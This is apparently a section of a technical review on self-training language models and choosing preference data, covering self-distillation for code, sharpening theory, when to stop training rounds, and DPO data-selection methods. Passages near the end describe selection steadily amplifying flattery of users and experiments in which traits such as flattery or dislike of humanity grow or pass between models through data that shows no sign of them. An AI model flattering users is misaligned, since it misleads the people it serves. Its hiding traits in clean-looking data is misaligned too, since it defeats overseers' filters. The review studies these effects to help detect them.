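Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, did not check whether the answers were correct. They sampled one solution from Qwen3-30B-Instruct for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the programs. The share of LiveCodeBench v6 problems the model solved on the first try rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

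This is surprising because training a model on its own ordinary samples should, on average, leave it unchanged. In the policy gradient formula from the previous section, accepting every answer makes the success rate 1 whatever the model does, so the gradient is zero. The sampling settings explain the result. Zhang and colleagues changed the temperature and used truncation, which removes the least likely tokens before each choice, so the training text came from an altered version of the model.

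One explanation for the improvement relies on two kinds of position in a program. At a *lock*, only one or a few tokens are right, such as the name of a variable defined earlier. At a *fork*, several continuations are reasonable, such as different algorithms. Sampling at a low temperature avoids mistakes at locks but explores too little at forks, and a high temperature does the opposite. Training on truncated samples removes unlikely tokens at locks while leaving several options open at forks.

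Small improvements at locks add up. If a program has 200 locks and the model chooses correctly at each one 99.5% of the time, it gets all of them right 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it gets all of them right 82% of the time. The model doesn't have to learn any new programming to improve this way.

Changing the original model's temperature did not have the same effect, as its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The fine-tuned model also produced more varied solutions. The share of problems solved at least once in five tries rose from 53.5% to 71.6%.

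The researchers then made the training data deliberately bad by sampling at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and some turned into a mixture of languages partway through. The model trained on them still reached 48.1% with the best evaluation settings they tried, so correct programs in the training data can't explain most of the gain.

Training on unfiltered programs, by contrast, made Lee and Liang's model worse. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and used different problems and a different model, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The results suggest that the effect of training without a selector depends heavily on the settings, so a team should compare the new model with the original before using it.

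There is good reason to doubt that this method would improve open-ended help. One wrong character can make a program fail, but an essay can still be useful with an odd word in it. Bad advice more often comes from misunderstanding the request or repeating a common error. These mistakes may be among the model's most likely answers, so removing unlikely tokens won't correct them and may make them more frequent. Zhang and colleagues did not test open-ended conversation, but their 30-billion-parameter models' scores stayed about the same on mathematics and other programming tasks.

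### Sharpening: what a model can gain from its own judgement

A model that judges its own answers gets no new information about the world, but it can still improve. It may be able to recognise a good answer that it seldom produces, and training can make that answer more common. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this sharpening.

To study it mathematically, they use the simplest possible self-judgement, the probability that the original model gives to a whole answer. A fully sharpened model always gives the answer that the original model considered most likely:

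$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

A model's most probable answer can be hard to find. Suppose a model begins with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, and has ten equally likely ways to continue after "Yes" but only one after "No". Choosing the most likely token at each step produces a "Yes" answer that has a probability of only 6%, while the "No" answer has a probability of 40%. Sampling many answers and comparing their probabilities would find the "No" answer.

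The number of samples needed depends on the *coverage coefficient*:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the best answer has a probability of 1% for every prompt, the coefficient is 100. If it has a probability of 50% for half the prompts and 0.1% for the other half, the coefficient is 501, almost entirely because of the second half. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to this coefficient. SFT on the most likely sampled answers comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit for some kinds of model.

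Even the most likely exact wording of a long answer may have a tiny probability. The researchers therefore also analyse a weaker goal, in which any answer with a nearly maximal log-probability is acceptable.

One test of the idea involved sampling 50 answers per problem and training on the most likely one. In relative terms, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on difficult mathematics and 12% on logic puzzles, but by only 2% on school mathematics, compared with the original model choosing the most likely token at each step. These figures use the best version saved during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

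Sharpening helps only when the model's preferred answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a popular misconception 45% of the time, complete sharpening reduces its accuracy from 40% to zero. Selecting by probability also favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the answer's probability. In the experiments, this sometimes selected answers without step-by-step reasoning. Model judges tend to favour longer answers.

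Dividing the log-probability by length, or choosing the most common final answer, usually worked better. In the yes-or-no example, counting final answers would favour "Yes". Fifty samples almost always included a correct answer, so a better way of choosing among them could have improved the results much more.

### A theory of repeated self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend this analysis to several rounds. In their theory, each new model rewards answers by its own log-probability, and a loss related to DPO trains the next model. The theory makes three main assumptions:

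- The type of model in use can represent the ideal result of each update.
- In every round and for every prompt, the most likely answer has a probability of at least *c*.
- In every round, the most likely answer is ahead of the runner-up by a fixed margin γ in log-probability.

Let *n* be the number of answer pairs per round, *T* the number of rounds and $\kappa_0$ the starting model's coverage coefficient. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

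$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

The second term in the brackets is the effect of a weak starting model. With 10,000 pairs and *c* = 0.01, it shrinks by a factor of about 3.3 per round. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a weak starting model, which a single round cannot do reliably.

Their assumptions weaken this conclusion. The minimum probability *c* applies to the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed 1/*c*, and the second term can't exceed the first. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. If the starting model is very uncertain, *c* is tiny, and the first term stays large however many rounds follow.

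The theorem also concerns confidence rather than correctness, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a success. Because the reward is a log-probability, the theory doesn't cover the written judgements in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which can draw on criteria that probability alone would miss. The number of rounds worth running depends on how much better the model is at judging than at answering, and on when the gains stop.

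### Matching the selector to the prompt

For programming tasks and mathematics problems with known answers, an automatic test is the best selector because an answer's tone, length or persuasiveness doesn't affect the result. However, an incomplete set of tests will accept the same faulty program every time, so it helps to read some of the accepted programs and add tests. Simple code can also check formatting instructions, such as a word limit or required headings.

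When a problem has a definite answer that nobody has worked out, a capable model can compare the final answers from many samples or run several different checks. A weak model is a poor choice for this. Factual questions need a judge that can consult a reliable source, since a model that believes a common error will probably accept it in its own answers. Similarly, GPT-4 graded mathematics better when Zheng and colleagues gave it a reference solution.

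For requests with many good answers, such as advice, explanations or writing, a reward model or a separate model judge is the practical choice. It should compare answers to the same prompt, because relative judgements are more reliable than scores out of five. The answers should be similar in length and compared in both orders. If the model has to judge itself, it is worth training it on some human rankings. People should still read a sample of the accepted answers in every round to look for faults that the judge repeatedly misses.

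People should make the final selection of answers to medical or legal questions and to requests the assistant may need to refuse. They need written rules and, for specialised subjects, expertise in the subject. These prompts are usually a small part of the dataset, so a team can have two people read each answer and discard it if they disagree.

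## Deciding how many rounds to run

A round of self-training helps only if the selected answers are better than the ones the model usually gives. As the model learns to write answers like the selected ones, that difference shrinks and the next round helps less. In most experiments, models improved little after two to four rounds, but any trait the selector wrongly favours can keep becoming more common.

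### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap. If *J* is the average quality of a set of answers, $\pi_t$ the model in round *t*, and $\pi_t^{\text{sel}}$ the answers its selector keeps, the gap is

$$\text{gap}_t = J(\pi_t^{\text{sel}}) - J(\pi_t)$$

If 30% of a model's answers are good and 66% of the selected ones are, a model that learned to reproduce the selected answers exactly would improve by 36 percentage points. Answer quality has to be measured against known solutions or by people, because the selector's own scores rise even when it selects for the wrong thing.

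A model that is right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap on each prompt by the room left for improvement. For accuracies of 30% and 66%, this relative gap is 36 points out of a possible 70, or 51%.

One study measured the gap between a base model's accuracy and its accuracy after selecting among its own answers. The model generated 128 answers to each question and then judged them. On mathematics, small or old models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap with almost any judging method. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, probably because a model that can't produce a fact can't check it either. Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, but selection added 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. The gap is therefore worth measuring before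 the first round, because some tasks don't justify any rounds of self-training.

### Why the gains stop

Song and colleagues then ran the loop repeatedly on school mathematics with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for all four models. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers without first writing out its reasoning, the gap fell almost to zero after one round.

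The answers also lost variety. The researchers measured this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. Pass@*k* rose from round to round when *k* was small but fell when *k* was large. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 40% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 1%. Its average accuracy rises from 40% to 45.5%, but pass@10 falls from 99% to 55%. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognise rare correct answers, so each round makes them rarer until the model settles on a wrong answer.

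Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to selection. After one round, the accuracy of the two smaller models rose by more than the gap because fine-tuning taught them to put the final answer where it would be scored. A large gain in the first round may therefore come partly from better formatting.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) offers a simple account of the slowdown. It assumes that a model's answering ability improves faster the further its judging ability is ahead, and that judging also improves, but more slowly. If judging starts 12 points ahead and improves a quarter as fast, answering can rise by 16 points in total, the initial 12 plus the 4 that judging gains in the meantime. The initial lead therefore limits the total improvement, however many rounds are run.

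Experiments on other tasks have found much the same pattern:

- *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trained a model to write spreadsheet formulas. Accuracy rose by 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 points in the first three rounds, then levelled off.
- *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite mathematical proofs. One measure of quality peaked in round 2 and two others in round 3, so the best round depended on the goal.
- *Better, Faster* (2026) ran two versions of the loop, STaR and ReST-EM, for five rounds on medical questions. Both improved at first and then got worse, possibly because easy questions dominated the training data. Rebalancing the data towards hard questions kept the score rising, but by less each time.

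Outside information can improve a model more than another round of self-training. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 4B with DPO on logic puzzles, using the model's own verdicts to decide which answers were correct. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. The third round's gain is well within the variation between repeated tests, and accuracy fell with other selection thresholds. Using the true solutions instead in the second round raised accuracy to 53.2%. Waiting until the third round to use them gave 52.6%, so the extra round of self-judgement had not helped.

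### Comparing the gains with an untrained model

By the third round, a gain is often only a point or two, which may be noise. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Phantom Gains*. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds and ran the same evaluation on a frozen copy that did not get this training. Any change in the frozen copy's results had to be measurement error.

The researchers tested the frozen copy twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, generating one answer per problem and always taking the most likely token. It solved six problems only in the second test and nine only in the first, so comparing the two tests would wrongly count six problems as learned and nine as lost. Most such differences came from the server processing many requests together.

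A common test for new abilities did no better. It counts a problem as newly learned if all 128 of the model's answers were wrong before training and at least one was right afterwards. By this test, the frozen copy learned 7 of 25 competition problems, even though it had not been trained. Requiring two correct answers reduced the error, but 5.8% of the unsolved problems still passed over 110 comparisons of the frozen model with itself.

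Xu and colleagues replaced this test with a stricter one:

1. Evaluate the untrained model 11 times on the same 60 competition problems, with 128 answers per problem each time. Together these give 1,408 answers per problem.
2. Sample 128 answers per problem from the trained model. For each problem, use Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely so many correct answers would be if training had changed nothing.
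3. Set the threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the improvements found across the 60 problems.
4. Take one of the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, treat it as if it came from a trained model, and run the same test against the other ten. Repeat this for each evaluation. The number of improvements found is the measured null.

The null was zero all 11 times. Under the study's final thresholds, a problem with five correct answers out of 1,408 before training counted as improved only if it had at least four out of 128 afterwards.

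The untrained model had solved 22 of the 60 problems at most five times in 1,408 tries. The table shows how many of these improved:

| Source of the training answers | Training runs | Rarely solved problems improved, out of 22 | Change in accuracy on all 60 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, selected by majority vote | 3 | 0 to 2 | −1.5 to +3.3 |
| The model, selected with known solutions | 1 | 2 | +1.8 |
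| The model, with the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | +1.6 |
| A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, selected with known solutions | 3 | 8 to 11 | +13.0 to +15.8 |

Sampling explains much of the difference. The majority vote used eight answers per problem. If the smaller model solves a problem five times in 1,408, a set of eight answers will include a correct one less than 3% of the time, and the other seven would probably outvote it. The larger model can supply correct answers that the smaller one almost never writes.

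These results don't rule out that self-training can teach a model to solve new problems. Of the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the model improved on five with the larger model's answers and on two with self-training, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also covered only one model family, three rounds and light training with LoRA.

Self-training also made the model worse at some problems. Xu and colleagues tested it on 1,163 problems, mostly ones it solved about half the time. After three rounds of training on answers selected with known solutions, average accuracy had risen by 5.6 points, but the model no longer reliably solved 106 problems that it had solved before. When majority voting selected the answers instead, it lost 88. A copy that received no further training typically lost eight. Borderline problems are easy to lose, so the rate would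 be lower on an ordinary test set.

The team can copy the control without extra training by evaluating the starting model several times, with new samples each time, and measuring how much the results vary. Xu and colleagues found that four evaluations were too few for a stable estimate and about nine were enough. For open-ended requests, the team can have a judge compare two sets of answers from the starting model. With 300 prompts and no ties, the win rate will usually fall between 44% and 56%, so a 53% win rate for a new model does not show improvement. Results also vary between training runs. The three majority-vote runs differed only in their random seed, yet one lowered accuracy and another raised it by 3.3 points.

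### Separating the effect of rounds from the effect of data

Later rounds often train on more data, so an improvement may come from the extra examples. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B. The model wrote short Lua programs and predicted what each would print. If it got a program wrong at least once in four tries, the program went into the training set with the output it printed when run. Each round retrained the original model on all the programs collected so far, which numbered 300, 900 and then 2,100.

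On a new exam of 2,340 programs, average accuracy over four runs rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, then 13.8%, then 16.7%. Training once on 2,100 programs that the original model had written and got wrong gave 14.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from having more corrected examples, and the remaining 2.1 points could be noise.

The first round had looked much better on an earlier exam, which consisted of 889 programs that the original model had failed to predict. One round raised the number of correct answers on that exam from 12 to between 92 and 131, but made almost no difference on the new exam. A team that tests its model on prompts chosen because the model failed them will probably also overestimate the effect of the first round.

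### A model that keeps writing new problems

If a loop stops improving because the model has learned all it can from its prompts, new prompts might help. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave a model only the names of topics, such as abstract algebra, and had it write new problems with worked solutions in every round. They kept a problem only if the model reached the same answer when it solved the problem again from scratch and when it solved a reworded version. They also dropped problems that the model in training already answered the same way every time.

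The model, called the student, then learned from a second copy of itself, the teacher. The teacher received the worked solution, while the student received only the question and generated its own answer. Training moved the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters were a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improved too, but more steadily.

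With Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU kept rising for longer than in most other experiments:

| Rounds | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 43.1% |
| 7 | 47.7% |
| 12 | 46.2% |
| 20 | 46.2% |

This is good evidence that two or three rounds is not a fixed limit. But the new problems don't explain the whole improvement, because ordinary SFT on problems the model had written itself reached only 38.3%, and the full method reached 38.1% without the moving average. How the model learned from the problems mattered at least as much as the supply of new ones.

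Much of the gain may also come from knowledge the model already had. The table shows results for answers given without reasoning first. When the original model reasoned first, it scored 69.9%, and self-training raised that only to 71.1%. The gain on school mathematics was larger, from 72.7% to 80.9%. Sick and colleagues say that the method can only amplify existing knowledge, and that its checks miss errors the model makes consistently. They didn't test whether the model improved on problems it had almost never solved, so their results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues.

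They also have no rule for when to stop if there are no labelled answers. They found the best number of rounds by comparing MMLU scores, which a team working on open-ended requests can't do. Scores on other tests can also move in the opposite direction from MMLU. In a version trained on three subjects at once, accuracy on a harder mathematics test fell from 56.5% to 51.6%.

### What repeated selection amplifies

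Each round strengthens whatever the selector prefers, whether or not anyone intended it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In their model of the process, a person sees *K* outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where *r* is the reward the person attaches to that output. The next model learns to reproduce the picked outputs exactly. They prove that

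$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the first model can reach. As long as outputs differ in reward, the average of $e^r$ goes up. It approaches its maximum, and the variance falls to zero. Only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. The theorem concerns the reward in the minds of the people choosing, so the outputs need not be true or useful.

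When *K* is large, the result after *t* rounds has a simple form:

$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

The distribution of answers after $t$ rounds is also the solution of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1/t$. Running more rounds therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty that keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point. Suppose 1% of answers initially flatter the user, and flattery adds 1 to the reward, all else equal. The share of flattering answers rises to 17% after three rounds, 60% after five and more than 99% after ten.

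Selection can introduce an unintended preference. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly trained an image model on its own pictures, favouring those that a classifier was most confident about. The rule didn't specify any kind of object, but some kinds became much more common than others. When they added real photographs, so that selected pictures made up about a third of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even and the classifier's confidence still rose.

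Real data caps this growth, even though each round of selection can still make an output up to *K* times as likely. If selected outputs make up a share *s* of the training data and fixed reference data the rest, and the first model matches the reference data, then no output can ever become more than

$$M = \frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

times as likely as it was at the start, provided *s* is below 1/*K*. With *K* = 4 and one selected example in six, the limit is 2.5, however many rounds follow. Many teams will want a larger share of selected answers than this guarantee allows, but keeping the original human-written examples in every round still pulls the model back towards them.

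Raters' tastes may change too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extended the theory to people whose tastes drift towards what the model shows them. If the model trains only on selected outputs, a kind of output with a large enough early lead takes over completely. The process settles in the same place from any starting point if training also includes enough reference data. Bringing in a few new raters in later rounds takes little effort and helps check for such drift.

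### Unwanted traits

Training on a model's own outputs doesn't necessarily amplify a trait if nothing selects for it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used a small fine-tuning set to give each model one of seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a dislike of humanity and a mystical, effusive tone. They then trained each new model on text from the one before and had GPT-4o-mini score the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a rise of at least 15 points, in the fourth round or later, as amplification.

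Under SFT, with each round restarting from the initial model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. Amplification was rare and hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew in a run with 24 starting examples, but faded almost completely with 26. In ten repeats of one such case with new random seeds, it never grew again. Flattery grew in five of ten repeats. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of answers, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. The models in these cases usually became less coherent, and one ended up writing almost nothing but emoji.

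DPO, by contrast, amplified superstitious optimism and the mystical tone in most runs that continued training from the latest model, sometimes to an extreme. Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected. The sentences became shorter, but the text stayed fairly coherent, so the change would be easier to miss. When each round restarted from the initial model, amplification disappeared in all but one configuration, and in that one it stopped after the second round.

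The SFT runs used the models' answers without a selector, so they don't show that SFT is safe when the selector gives higher scores to answers with the trait, as RAFT's reward model did with emoji. The DPO runs always labeled the newest model's answers as preferred, which pushed the trait in the same direction every time. All the traits came from small datasets, and the researchers used only 12 questions to measure each one.

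Reading the training data can also miss problems. Roe and colleagues note that unwanted traits can transfer from one model to another through data that contains no mention of them and passes a filter.

### What to measure and when to stop

Before the first round, the team should set aside one group of prompts for deciding when to stop and another for the final test. After each round, it can make these checks:

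| Check | Method | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Have people compare a selected answer with a random one to the same prompt, without knowing which is which | The selected answer wins fewer than about 60 of 100 comparisons |
| Progress | Compare the new model with the best one so far, correcting for length | The gain is no larger than the differences between repeated tests of the starting model |
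| Losses | Sample several answers per prompt before and after the round | The model fails more prompts it used to handle than the starting model does when retested |
| Variety | Count the prompts with at least one good answer among many samples | The count falls while single answers improve |
| Broken output | Track length, repetition and answers that reach the token limit | Any sudden change |
| Traits | Ask the same questions about flattery, tone and refusals every time | A steady rise or fall over several rounds |

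Checking for broken output takes little work and can catch failures that don't show up in the training signal. In one of the reinforcement learning runs by Xu and colleagues, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 77.9% to 85.1% as the model was falling into endless repetition. The share of test answers that hit the token limit rose from 47% to 96%.

A sudden fall in new content is another possible signal to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, trained a small language model on the previous round's text and measured how much worse it predicted the new round's text. They recommend stopping when this difference stays below 10% of its first value for two rounds. In a 15-round experiment with R-Zero, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes its own mathematics questions, the difference reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked in round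 4 and began to decline in round 9. The usual measures of variety gave no warning. This method needs no labels, but nonsense is also hard to predict, so a high value doesn't prove that the new data is useful.

Three rounds is a sensible plan for an assistant trained with SFT. The team should save every model, restart each round from the same initial model, and keep the human-written examples in the training set. If two rounds in a row bring no improvement larger than the noise, it should stop and use the best saved model, which may not be the last. It also has reason to stop at once if safety falls or an unwanted trait grows, even when the win rate is still rising.

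If the gap is still large but the model has stopped improving, the problem is probably in the training step, such as a learning rate that is too low. If the gap has closed, the team needs something from outside the loop, such as harder prompts, a better selector, or correct answers from people or a stronger model. *SWE-growth* (2026) found that a larger pool of programming tasks supported more rounds and raised the final score from 32.0% to 33.3%. But the score on a different kind of computer task fell from 17.5% to 16.1%, so new prompts should cover everything the assistant has to do.

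## Choosing a subset of preference data

When self-training stops improving a model, a team can bring in outside judgement by running DPO on a preference dataset. These datasets are large, and some of their labels are wrong. Most of the experiments below use UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs. Its labels come from GPT-4, which scored several models' answers to each prompt. Several research groups report that a model can do better when trained on only part of such a dataset, but they disagree about which part. Some keep the pairs with the clearest difference between the two answers, and others keep the pairs whose answers are closest.

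### How one pair acts on the model

A pair's DPO loss depends on how much training has changed the probabilities of its two answers. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by 2 and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3. The preferred answer is now about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the pair's margin is

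$$m = \beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] = 0.1 \times [2 - (-3)] = 0.5$$

and its loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. The pair pushes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The part in square brackets makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor 1 − σ(*m*) is the pair's weight, which is 0.38 here. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the weights differ only once the model has learned something:

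| Pair | Change in log-probability, preferred / rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair before training | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The example above | +2 / −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| The same pair, mislabelled | −3 / +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| A trivial pair | +10 / −30 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The trivial pair, mislabelled | −30 / +10 | −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| A very hard pair | +1 / +1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

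A trivial pair, such as a full answer next to an empty one, soon reaches a large margin. Its weight then drops to almost nothing, so the pair wastes some compute but does little harm.

A mislabelled pair gains weight as the model learns from similar, correctly labelled pairs. Swapping the labels of a pair with margin *m* multiplies its weight by $e^m$. At a margin of 4, one mislabelled pair has as much weight as 55 correct pairs of the same kind. If a quarter of these pairs are mislabelled, their effects cancel those of the correct pairs at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1, and further training doesn't make the model more confident.

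A very hard pair has the right label, but the model can't identify what makes the preferred answer better. For example, one answer may contain a subtle error that the model doesn't detect. The margin stays near zero and the weight near 0.5, so the pair keeps influencing the model's updates, and the model may memorise accidental features of the two answers. Hard pairs and mislabelled pairs can have the same margin, which makes them difficult for a filter to separate.

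### Keeping the clearest pairs

A large margin is a sign that the label is right. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, select pairs this way with a method called BeeS:

1. Train a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset.
2. For every pair, calculate the implicit margin $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ from the small model's probabilities before and after this training.
3. Have a separate reward model score both answers, and take the difference as the external margin.
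4. Convert each margin into a probability that the label is right, by mapping a chosen range of margins onto the range from 0 to 1.
5. Combine the two probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and keep the pairs with the highest result:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.8 combine to 0.94, but 0.8 and 0.3 combine to only 0.63, so a preference pair usually needs a large margin from both sources to rank near the top. However, a margin at the upper end of the range becomes a probability of exactly 1, and the formula then gives 1 for almost any value of the other probability. A reimplementation can avoid this by capping the probabilities slightly below 1.

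The two margins were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, and neither was reliable alone. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.2-3B after training on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
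| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

The pairs with the most negative implicit margins did severe damage on all three datasets. The training loss fell about as quickly on these pairs as on the best ones, so a falling loss doesn't show that the data is good.

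Deng and colleagues then selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, to train two versions of Llama-3-8B. One had only been through SFT, and the other was Meta's official assistant. They also used a version of the dataset with answers from the official assistant. These are length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Model and answers | Random 10% | 10% with the most similar answers | BeeS 10% | All pairs |
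|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, original answers | 12.3% | 13.9% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Official assistant, original answers | 22.7% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| SFT model, assistant's answers | 11.6% | 11.1% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Official assistant, assistant's answers | 31.5% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

Random selection did worse than the full dataset in all four cases, so using fewer pairs doesn't explain the gains from BeeS. The paper reports an improvement of 3 to 8 points over the full dataset, but with the length correction, the improvement ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen-2.5-14B to 8.0 for Mistral-7B.

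The number of pairs a team needs also depends on β. With a smaller β, pairs keep their weight longer. At β = 0.01, the trivial pair in the earlier example would have a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.02. At that setting, training the official assistant on 3,000 selected pairs worked about as well as training it on the full dataset, which was 20 times as large.

BeeS also helped when a model generated the pairs itself. Over three rounds of DPO, the official assistant reached a corrected win rate of 48.5% when Deng and colleagues kept 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round, compared with 44.5% when they kept all 20,000.

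### Leaving out the hardest pairs

According to *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), even a correctly labelled pair can do harm if it is too difficult for the model. The paper's method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset randomly in half, trains one model on each half, and uses each model to calculate the DPO loss on the pairs it wasn't trained on. It does this for three different splits and averages each pair's three losses. It then trains on the half of the dataset with the lowest average loss, from easy to hard.

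The six preliminary models together take about as much training as three full runs. Smaller models can rank the pairs with less compute, but a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own.

Training on UltraFeedback with Selective DPO instead of ordinary DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Without the length correction, the gains were 16 and 10 points, and the researchers acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer answers. They also chose the 50% cut-off using the same AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. MT-Bench scores rose only from 7.3 to 7.4 for Mistral and from 7.7 to 8.0 for Llama.

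To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues swapped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. This didn't help, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause. But swapping helps only if most of the labels are wrong. If 40% of the swapped pairs had been mislabelled, 60% would be wrong after the swap.

Their results for models of different sizes are better evidence. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the model's size, so some of the pairs that hurt the smaller model were probably correct but too hard for it.

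### Keeping pairs that are hard to tell apart

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They calculate each pair's implicit margin, which they call the reward gap, using an existing assistant and the same model before preference training, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They reason that a pair with a gap near zero has a higher weight than one with a large positive gap, so the model has more to learn from it.

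That reasoning covers only part of the gradient. When two answers are almost identical, the terms in square brackets nearly cancel, so the pair has little effect on training despite its weight. The method also ranks negative gaps below zero, so it first selects the pairs where the existing assistant disagrees most strongly with the label. If the assistant disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, the selection contains only disagreements and none of the close calls that should be selected according to the theory.

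Qi, Xu and Jin trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tülu 3 project on preference pairs from four datasets, and selecting a tenth of the pairs brought small gains. The selected tenth gave length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates of 17.9% to 20.6%, compared with 17.8% to 18.7% for the full datasets. It beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points, which is about the sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

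The margin between two answers says nothing about whether either is good. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, therefore use both the average and the variance of the scores. For a prompt with *n* answers that score $s_1, \dots, s_n$, these are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\mu)^2$$

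The method drops the third of prompts whose answers have the highest variance in score, then keeps the half of the rest with the highest average scores. For example, it would prefer a prompt whose two answers score 8 and 9, with an average of 8.5 and a variance of 0.25, to one with scores of 3 and 4, which has the same variance but an average of 3.5, or one with scores of 3 and 9, which has a variance of 9.

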